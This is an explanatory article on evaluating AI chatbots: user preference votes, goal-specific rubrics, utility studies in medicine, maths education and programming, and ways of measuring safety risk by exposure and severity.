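| User's weight on accuracy | Chance of picking a 10 over a 7 | Chance of picking a 7 over a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (16% of users) | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 57% | 73% |
| 1.6 times the average (75th percentile) | 61% | 83% |

Voters avoided bad answers much more than they rewarded perfect ones. They penalized errors less on the kinds of request where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

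Some of the 16% who appear not to care about the truth may care but fail to spot the errors, and others may have caught mistakes by the judge. The figure also depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. When they dropped that assumption, the data fitted just as well with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers.

Some users like style features that others dislike. The average user slightly prefers answers with a table, choosing them over otherwise identical answers 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer no table, and 46% dislike emoji. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers.

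#### Choosing an answer for each user

To find out how much these differences matter, Fradkin and colleagues collected ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimates. The baseline was always Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. The win rates below are the choice model's predictions, not votes by real people on the chosen answers.

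| How the answer is chosen | Predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| Best of ten Gemini answers for the average user | 56% |
| Best of ten Gemini answers for this user | 61% |
| One model picked before it answers, from the prompt and 40 of the user's past votes | 54% |
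| One Gemini answer, with instructions describing this user's tastes (100 prompts) | 68% |

Choosing a model by the prompt alone adds little, partly because Gemini's own answer is the best choice for 61% of prompts. Also considering the user's tastes changes the answer in 64% of cases, and the user prefers the new answer 68% of the time. The models behind these better-liked answers average 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 68 for the models chosen by prompt alone and 70 for Gemini, so a buyer who ranked the ten models by benchmark would miss this gain.

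Much of the gain comes from having several drafts to choose from. When a user's tastes are known, choosing among ten Gemini answers gives about two-thirds of the benefit of choosing among answers from ten different models. For the average user, the ten Gemini answers do slightly better, so using different models helps mainly when the user's tastes are known.

Telling Gemini what the user likes works about as well as choosing among ten models and requires only one answer. But links account for 42% of the gain from these instructions. If links counted for nothing, the win rate would fall from 68% to 61%. The choice model scores answers higher for including links even if the links don't work, so it can overrate an answer for a reader who clicks on them.

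The exact percentages are unlikely to hold today because all ten models are old. More basically, the votes mostly can't be traced to individual voters over time, so the researchers can't tell whether two votes differ because two people have different tastes or because one person wanted different things on different days. Their simulations assume lasting tastes. If much of the variation comes from changing goals, knowing the person will help less than the 65% figure suggests, and knowing the goal will help more. Changing goals are plausible, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried on ChatGPT within six months of signing up.

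A user's taste also differs from their goal. The diner and the owner might both like short answers without emoji, but a system that had learned this from 40 votes would still have no information about why either of them wanted a review.

### Rubrics for particular goals

A more direct way to measure fit is to write a different rubric for each goal. Rubrics can share the same criteria and differ in the weights. If $s_c(x)$ is output $x$'s score on criterion $c$, and $w_{g,c}$ is the weight of that criterion for goal $g$, then the output's score for that goal is

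$$Q_g(x) = \sum_c w_{g,c}\,s_c(x)$$

Suppose a chatbot writes two drafts of the restaurant review. Draft A is plain and true. Draft B invents the tiramisu but adds notes explaining three idioms. An evaluator scores both out of 10:

| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B | Diner's weight | Learner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the meal | 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reads naturally | 8 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
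| Explains the language | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Total for the diner** | **9.4** | **5.9** | | |
| **Total for the learner** | **4.4** | **8.6** | | |

The drafts and their scores on each criterion are the same for both people, but the ranking reverses. With equal weights, Draft B would win 7.3 to 6.7, and the diner would get the draft with the invented dessert.

There is some evidence that expert readers change their criteria in this way. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They reduced the answers to seven kinds of problem. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. The editors first said whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted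 the problems they found.

| Problem | Kind of text where it best predicted the "slop" label | Agreement between editors (AC1) | Agreement between editors (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information for the length | News | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Irrelevant content | News | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Factual errors | Short answers | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | News | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Repetitive or formulaic structure | Short answers | 0.15 | 0.13 |
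| Poor coherence | News | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Unsuitable tone | News | 0.24 | 0.01 |

For news, the label was mostly associated with padding, digressions, bias and poor style, while for short answers it was associated with factual errors and bad structure. A single rubric with fixed weights would fit at least one of these kinds of text badly.

Part of the difference may reflect length. The news articles averaged 871 words and the answers 55, so the answers had little room for padding. Factual errors may also matter more in news than the results suggest, because editors can highlight only the mistakes they notice. The study also uses the kind of text as a stand-in for readers' goals, but people can want different things from the same article, as when one person skims it for news and another checks a quotation.

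The editors agreed fairly well on where the problems were. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapped. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was better for news alone. These results support asking about specific problems instead of overall quality, though they don't show that the specific judgements are reliable. Kappa can be very low when a label is rare, so Shaib and colleagues put more trust in AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. Four of the seven problems pass their threshold of 0.5 on AC1, but none comes close on kappa.

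Model judges did worse. Given the same guide as the editors, GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop, while the editors called about 35% slop, and its agreement with them was no better than chance (a kappa of 0.01). DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did about as badly. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that a good rubric will make a model judge agree with experts.

Separate rubrics also catch changes that help with one goal and hurt another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested different instructions on two small models. Stricter formatting instructions made both models better at extracting data. But adding generic rules to the user's prompt reduced one model's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a test of answering from sources with correct citations. The extraction results alone would not have shown this drop. The test is small, and larger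 models may be less sensitive to such changes.

### Finding out what the user wants

A goal-specific rubric doesn't help if the evaluator picks the wrong goal, and asking the user works only in some cases. Ram and colleagues describe three reasons a request may leave something open. The user may not care, as when the diner is happy for either the gnocchi or the waiter to come first. The user may know the answer but not have said it, as when the diner forgot to mention skipping dessert. Or the user may not have decided yet but would recognize a good version when they saw it.

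A chatbot should ask a simple question only in the second case. In the first, an evaluator shouldn't penalize it for either choice, but might reasonably penalize it for asking. In the third, the user has no answer to give.

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third case. A user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft too neutral, and requests "a unique tone", but doesn't know which tone when the chatbot asks. One later draft is too emotional and the next is too distant. The user realizes only after seeing both that they want something restrained but still revealing.

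In one study, researchers built simulated users who start with vague wishes and can state a specific one only after the chatbot has brought it up. They then trained small models to help these users work out what they wanted, and scored models by the share of wishes uncovered. Instructing a model to help, without training it, had mixed results. In a drawing task, the instructions lowered one model's score from 45.6% to 40.0% because it mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer. In creative writing, they raised another model's score from 35.2% to 39.0% because it offered concrete options.

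That result partly follows from how the researchers designed the simulated users. A test with 75 people doing writing tasks is better evidence. They were more satisfied with the specially trained model and finished sooner when using it. Satisfaction is still a preference rating, though, and has the same weaknesses as other ratings.

If users discover their goals along the way, evaluators have to decide which version to score against. Scoring against the user's initial goal penalizes a chatbot that helped them find a better one, while scoring against their final goal favours a chatbot that talked them into something easy to deliver. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who begin with no direction, but their simulation leaves this out because its users can only discover wishes that the researchers gave them. Evaluators can at least record both goals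 and score the output against each. A large difference between the scores would be a reason to read the conversation.

Evaluators can avoid some of the guesswork by starting from known goals. They can recruit people who ate out last night, or who are learning a language, and before these people open the chatbot, ask them what they need. This costs more than classifying logs and covers fewer situations, but evaluators don't have to rely on an AI model to infer the goal from a few messages.

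### When the goal itself is the problem

An output can fit the user's goal perfectly and still not be good quality, even when the goal is known for certain. For the learner with homework due, a rubric based on the goal of having something to hand in would give full marks to a polished review. But the better an output scores on that rubric, the less reason the learner has to write anything. A rubric based on the motive of learning English would give higher marks to a few useful phrases and comments on the learner's own attempt.

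Judging an output by the user's motive can also be wrong. The learner may be an overworked adult who already writes well and only needs the certificate. An evaluator who decides that such people ought to want to learn is judging the output by their own values. It is safer to let users say what they want over the longer term, and to report fit with the goal and fit with the motive separately when the two conflict. Neither rubric measures whether the learner's English improved, which would require a later test.

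The owner's goal and motive don't conflict, but a rubric for this goal would give points for sounding like a real customer. A review could get a perfect score and still harm the people it misleads, so an evaluator needs to measure that harm separately.

Matching outputs to goals can also give people a reason to lie. If the chatbot asks what the review is for, the owner can pose as a diner who ate there last night and supply a list of dishes. The evaluator would then apply the diner's rubric, and the fake review would match every detail the owner supplied.

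## Measuring whether the output helped

An evaluator who knows the user's real goal still has to find out whether the output helped the user reach it. The language learner might give a thumbs up to a chatbot's clear and correct explanation of an English idiom. But they are no better off for having used the chatbot if they misunderstand the explanation, forget it by the next day, or have a dictionary that would have explained the idiom just as well.

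### Utility as a change in ability

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure utility, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used an AI system. They describe ability with several indicators instead of one number. For the learner, these might be a score on a writing test and the time needed to write a page. If the indicators are $I_1, \dots, I_K$, then the capability of user $u$ with goal $G$ in setting $D$ at time $t$ is

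$$\mathbf{C}(u,G,D,t) = (I_1, I_2, \dots, I_K)$$

and the utility of system $y$ is

$$\mathbf{U}(u,G,y,D,t) = \mathbf{C}_{\text{after}}(u,G,y,D,t) - \mathbf{C}_{\text{before}}(u,G,D,t)$$

The subtraction works indicator by indicator, so a user can gain on one and lose on another.

To measure help in the moment, an evaluator compares what a user can do with the system to what the same user can do without it at that point. To measure lasting change, the evaluator compares the user's unaided performance after a period of use with their performance before they first tried the system.

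Suppose a learner scores 50 out of 100 on a writing test before trying a chatbot. Two months later, they score 85 with the chatbot and 55 without it. The help in the moment is 30 points and the lasting change is 5 points. But if similar learners who took the same classes and never used the chatbot went from 50 to 65, the chatbot probably left the learner's unaided score 10 points lower than it would have been.

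Both baselines can therefore mislead. Comparing the learner with their own past credits the chatbot with what the classes taught. Comparing them with their current unaided performance makes the chatbot look more useful if the learner fell behind by depending on it. If the learner had reached 65 without help, the chatbot's contribution would be only 20 points. A comparison group that doesn't use the system solves both problems. Mondal and Bhardwaj's measurement plan compares people working alone, the AI working alone, and people using the AI.

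### A hypothetical coding assistant

Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their approach with an invented company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports a pass@k score of 89%, meaning that for 89% of programming problems, at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests. It also reports that engineers finish work items 32% faster. A conventional evaluation adds the engineers' own estimates of their productivity and a win rate against the company's current tool, and leads to a recommendation to adopt DevAssist.

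The proposed evaluation has four stages:

| Stage | What the evaluator does | DevAssist example |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders and goals | Lists the people affected and what they want | Senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers, and users of the company's software |
| Constructs and indicators | Defines the abilities that matter and how to measure them | Engineering speed, learning, security, collaboration and users' trust |
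| Mechanisms | Predicts how use could change those abilities | Juniors who rely on the assistant may get worse at solving problems alone |
| Measurement | Tests the predictions over time, separately for each group | +0.4 for seniors, −0.3 for juniors, −0.5 for security review |

Each score in the last row is a weighted sum of a group's indicators. If the company had 3,000 seniors, 1,750 juniors and 250 security reviewers, the average weighted by group size would be +0.11, and the company might deploy the assistant without learning that it made the juniors worse off. Weighting by group size also understates the security problem, since a flaw that 250 reviewers miss can reach every customer. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that a decision may require a single number, but they want evaluators to report the separate results too.

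All of these scores are invented. They show how the method would work, and are no evidence that coding assistants harm junior engineers.

### Three ways evaluations miss utility

Mondal and Bhardwaj call the first failure proxy displacement, which happens when evaluators treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. For example, code can pass its tests and still be unsafe. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research that found a known type of vulnerability in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's code completions. In American healthcare, an algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score.

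Temporal collapse means mistaking someone's performance at one moment, often with the AI's help, for lasting ability. Some mental-health chatbots reduce symptoms in the first two or three weeks, but the evidence that the benefit lasts is weak and mixed.

Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides people for whom the system works badly. For example, personalized learning software can raise a class's average score while the weakest students gain least.

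The paper supports these categories with 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law. Mondal and Bhardwaj selected cases where a system did well on a measurement but had a problem that the measurement missed, so the list shows a pattern but not how often good scores go with poor results. Several of the cases, including the healthcare algorithm and a study of hospital alarms, don't involve generative AI. At least one is a prediction, based on older research on memory, that AI-written summaries could weaken learning. Randomized experiments provide stronger evidence because they compare people who had the AI with similar people who didn't.

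### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

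The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants each read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

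They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The models did much better alone than people did with their help:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the fourth group had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition than people with a chatbot, and they were about as good at choosing an action. Compared with what people would otherwise have used, the chatbots' utility was therefore negative for identifying conditions and close to zero for choosing an action.

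Information got lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added details later in only 7 of those. Second, users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers, so users did little better than picking at random.

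The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

An accuracy score would have made the chatbots look ready for public use. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. User ratings would probably have missed the problem too, because participants didn't know the right answers. One participant made their decision partly because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

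AI models playing the patients were no substitute for real people. They identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is a problem for Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal to use simulated users as a cheaper way to estimate utility. They would first calibrate the simulations with data from real users and would not certify a system based on simulations alone. The medical results suggest that this calibration is essential and may be difficult.

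The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs more fully or follow advice more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

### Practice and exams in a mathematics class

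In medicine, the user needs a good decision today, but a student also needs to be able to work without the chatbot later. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured performance both with the chatbot and later without it, in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students.

The experiment took place at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students first solved practice problems using their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions designed with teachers' input to protect learning. A third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without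 any help.

The table sets the average grade of the group without AI at 100.

| Group | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Students with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried to answer the problems themselves. But even GPT Tutor, which more than doubled practice grades, didn't raise exam grades.

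A school that looked only at practice grades would have concluded that both tutors were a great success. GPT-4's benchmark score would have been even less useful, because it would be the same for both tutors. Ratings wouldn't have revealed the difference either. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students using GPT Base didn't notice they were learning less.

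The exam came straight after the practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered months later. The students with GPT Base may still have learned something from the session, but less than their classmates. One experiment with a 2023 model can't establish how AI affects learning in general. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the effort that leads to learning. FutureEd adds that the paper doesn't settle whether AI is harming learning, or by how much.

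### How fast do programmers think they are?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested whether professionals know if a tool helps them. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 programmers working on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Listing the tasks before the coin flip mattered because AI can make people write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces. A count of lines or completed pieces would then rise even if the programmers achieved no more.

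The researchers estimated the change in working time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time without AI}]} - 1$$

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, so a task that took 100 minutes without it would take 119 minutes with it. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

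Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Coding benchmarks did not indicate a slowdown, and the programmers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. Some also said that AI made the work less effortful. If that is right, the tool had a benefit that completion time doesn't capture, which is a reason to use several indicators.

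#### Newer evidence on programmers

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. These are the estimates from both trials:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 programmers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
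| Second trial, new programmers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If the trial is missing the tasks where AI saves the most time, the true gain is probably larger than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

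Other methods suggest large time savings on some work. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR estimates that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. METR treats this as an upper limit on their productivity gain, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. Epoch AI analysed the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models supplied those time estimates, so they are uncertain too.

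Measuring speed can also overstate value. Someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the time saved is worth little. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

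Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. AI probably makes many experienced programmers faster now, but these sources don't provide a reliable figure for how much.

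### Field testing and FRAME

The medical, school and programming experiments each covered a narrow set of tasks. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call for broader field testing, in which researchers observe hundreds or thousands of people using AI under partly controlled conditions. A field test has several sessions over days or weeks, because people change how they use a system as they get used to it. It also needs random assignment, realistic but safe scenarios, and the usual protections for human subjects. A pilot by NIST, the US standards agency, also includes field tests.

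A field test can measure what happens when people use an output. If a chatbot drafting a diner's restaurant review invents a tiramisu, a benchmark would only count the error, while researchers running a field test can also find out whether the diner notices it, how long the correction takes, and whether the false detail ends up on the review site.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes an organization that would run such tests for many sectors, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. One of its two main parts would be a "testing sandbox", where large online panels would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened. The software would log whether participants used the AI, how many steps they took, and when they overrode the AI or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would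 run through the same tasks without people.

People and model judges would use the same rubrics to label the panel sessions and the scripted ones. A transport company could then see which parts of route planning the AI handles well in scripted sessions but badly with real users. The company might still need experienced dispatchers for those parts.

The second part, a "metrics hub", would turn the results into regular public indicators. These fall into six groups: how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to organizations, and longer-term effects on society. One indicator might measure how much extra work speakers of a particular dialect must do to get the same result.

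The design addresses one lesson of the medical trial by comparing panels with scripted sessions, which would show how much of the model's performance is lost when people use it. Measuring utility would also require some people to do the same tasks without AI. Panel members' reports need checking against the logs, given how wrong METR's programmers were about their own speed. Because the panels work on safe substitutes for risky tasks, a tool that helps them may still fail a dispatcher during a real emergency. The paper presents a plan, so it is too early to judge whether the indicators would predict outcomes in real organizations.

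### Is it worth the cost and delay?

Outcome studies cost more than benchmarks, but how much more varies widely. METR paid the programmers in its first trial $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000. The 1,298 participants in the medical trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense. Still, a company that spends heavily on developing a medical chatbot could easily afford to test it on a thousand people.

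Mondal and Bhardwaj reply to the cost objection by comparing the cost of an evaluation with the harm it prevents. This is a good argument for evaluating a chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people, but a much weaker one for evaluating a chatbot that helps people write restaurant reviews, where a bad result does little harm. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that benchmarks remain useful for low-stakes work and for quick comparisons during development.

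Delay is a more serious problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* came out in February 2026, but its data collection ended in October 2024, and the three models it tested were already old by publication. METR released its first trial faster, in July 2025, a month after the period it covered. But even with fast publication, a study of the effects of six months of chatbot use takes at least six months.

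Some findings may still hold when new models replace the ones tested. People will probably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important, and students will still be tempted to copy answers. A developer can also repeat an old trial with each new model, using the same scenarios and scoring rules, which is cheaper than designing a new trial. But METR's second trial shows that repeating a study can become harder as people's habits change. If nobody is willing to work without AI, researchers have no comparison group. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

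Some goals, such as writing a poem for a friend's funeral or having company on a lonely evening, have no outcome that an evaluator could sensibly measure. The evaluator could ask users a few weeks later whether they were glad they had used the chatbot. This is still a preference rating, but it is better informed than a thumbs up given in the moment. Counting minutes of conversation would be proxy displacement, because a lonely person might talk for hours and feel worse. It is better to report the answers as preference ratings than to invent a measure of utility.

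The restaurant owner's goal, by contrast, is easy to measure by counting extra customers. Mondal and Bhardwaj's first stage would also include the review's readers as stakeholders, so the same fake review could have high utility for the owner and negative utility for them.

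## Measuring safety risk

A reader who believes the owner's fake review loses an evening and some money. Bad advice about medicines can cost someone their life, so an evaluator needs to know how bad each kind of harm is as well as how often it happens. Safety engineers multiply the two. If harm of kind $h$ has likelihood $p_h$ per conversation and severity $s_h$, the total risk is

$$R = \sum_h p_h\,s_h$$

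Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in 1 of 100 conversations and recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in 1 of 100,000. If the evaluator treats the dosing error as 10,000 times as bad and multiplies each error's frequency by its severity, the wrong hours add 0.01 to the risk and the dosing error adds 0.1. The dosing error adds ten times as much risk, though it happens a thousand times less often.

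Most safety tests report either a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, or a pass rate, which is the share of its responses that a judge calls safe. Neither rate measures the likelihood of harm, because the testers chose the requests, and real users may make them far more or less often. The rates also don't reflect severity, since a rude joke and a lethal instruction each count as one failure.

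### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) cover only predefined risks, such as toxic language or known tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar problems, and only two look for risks nobody had predicted.

Yu and colleagues found that pass-or-fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 of the benchmarks they reviewed (79%). Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those base their severity grades on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement or an AI model's labels, or give no reason. One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second checked the results, and Yu and colleagues treat the counts as indicative. Desai and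 colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models differently.

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide the worst cases. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent protected by a filter. No attack counted as a success under pass-or-fail scoring, but one episode (2%) reached a severe level on a graded scale.

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide partial improvements, because a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful request gets the same mark as full compliance. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used human grades for the severity of both the request and the response. The response was less harmful than the request in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%.

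Evaluators need to decide how far apart severity grades are before adding them up. To test chatbots' replies to teenagers with mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues had experts convert the levels of a clinical scale from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. On the original scale, three level 1 cases have the same total as one level 3 case. After the conversion, the three cases total 0.3 and the level 3 case counts as 1.

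### Adjusting for how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for likelihood. If a model refuses a share $r_c$ of test requests in category $c$, and such requests make up a share $q_c$ of real use, the estimated exposure is

$$E_c = (1-r_c)\,q_c$$

They illustrate the method with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the frequencies come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model is too old for the numbers to describe current systems, but the example shows how the method works. The last column below gives each result recalculated from the printed rates.

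| Category | Refusal rate, as printed | Share of real requests | Exposure, as printed | Exposure, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The first two results are right, but the last two don't follow from the formula. For violence, $0.194 \times 0.0079$ is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, $0.152 \times 0.0593$ is about 0.0090.

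An appendix to the same paper gives the refusal rates the other way round, 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so the main text seems to have swapped both the rates and the results. Sexual content has the highest exposure with either set of rates, but the printed table puts violence first.

At the appendix's rates, a million requests would include about 11,500 unrefused requests for sexual content, 1,200 about violence, 69 about hate and 11 about self-harm. The largest count is about 1,000 times the smallest, although the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%.

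These are rough estimates. AIR 2024 marks some responses as ambiguous, and the formula counts these as exposure along with the harmful ones. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test requests in the same category. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical and aim only for the right order of magnitude.

Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm request in AIR 2024, so the formula gives an exposure of zero, but its true exposure could be higher. The published refusal rates in that category are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only 90 such requests. If a model passes all of $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 90 requests, that is 3.3%, or 17 unrefused requests per million. This is more than the estimate of 11 for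 Haiku, so we can't tell from this test which of the two models is safer.

### Adding severity

Risk depends on severity as well as exposure. The weights in this table are invented, and each one represents how bad an average unrefused request in that category is.

| Category | Unrefused requests per million | Invented severity weight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 11,500 | 1 | 11,500 |
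| Violence and extremism | 1,200 | 20 | 24,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 69 | 10 | 690 |
| Self-harm | 11 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Violence moves from second place to first, and self-harm moves from last to third, almost level with sexual content. An evaluator could defend the weight of 1,000 for self-harm, but could also defend 3,000, which would raise its risk to 33,000 and put it first.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) handles this kind of uncertainty by estimating likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude. The method comes from industries like nuclear power and aerospace. It avoids precise probabilities for advanced AI because many of the most important failures are rare or have never happened. In the table above, three of the four risks fall between 10,000 and 100,000, so an assessor using tenfold bands would rank hate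 lowest and not rank the other three against each other.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate harm in money instead of inventing weights for it. Yu and colleagues estimate the annual copyright liability of a platform with about 1,000 daily users, who make 3.65 million requests a year. They assume that 1% of requests try to get around the safeguards, that 0.6% of those succeed, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives an expected liability of about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. An award of $2.9 million, near the top of the historical range, would raise the estimate to about $1.3 million. They had no figure for how many of the attempts concern copyright, so they assumed that all of them do.

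Exposure also depends on how popular a model is. In the mental-health test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time in scenarios involving a suicide attempt. Yet Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential for harm is about 14 times as large, mainly because they assume it accounts for 59% of use and Claude for 3%. A health authority could use this estimate to decide which models to examine first. A model's popularity doesn't change the risk to an individual student, so a school choosing a chatbot should compare failures per conversation instead.

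### The user's purpose

The same restaurant review can be honest if a diner writes it and fake if the owner does, but a judge that sees only the text has to give both the same safety score. The user's circumstances also affect the risk. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) sets out a rubric that rates the likelihood of harm to a particular user from 1 to 7, separately from its severity. Advice to take on a large debt might suit someone with a steady salary, but the rubric rates harm as virtually certain for someone with no income.

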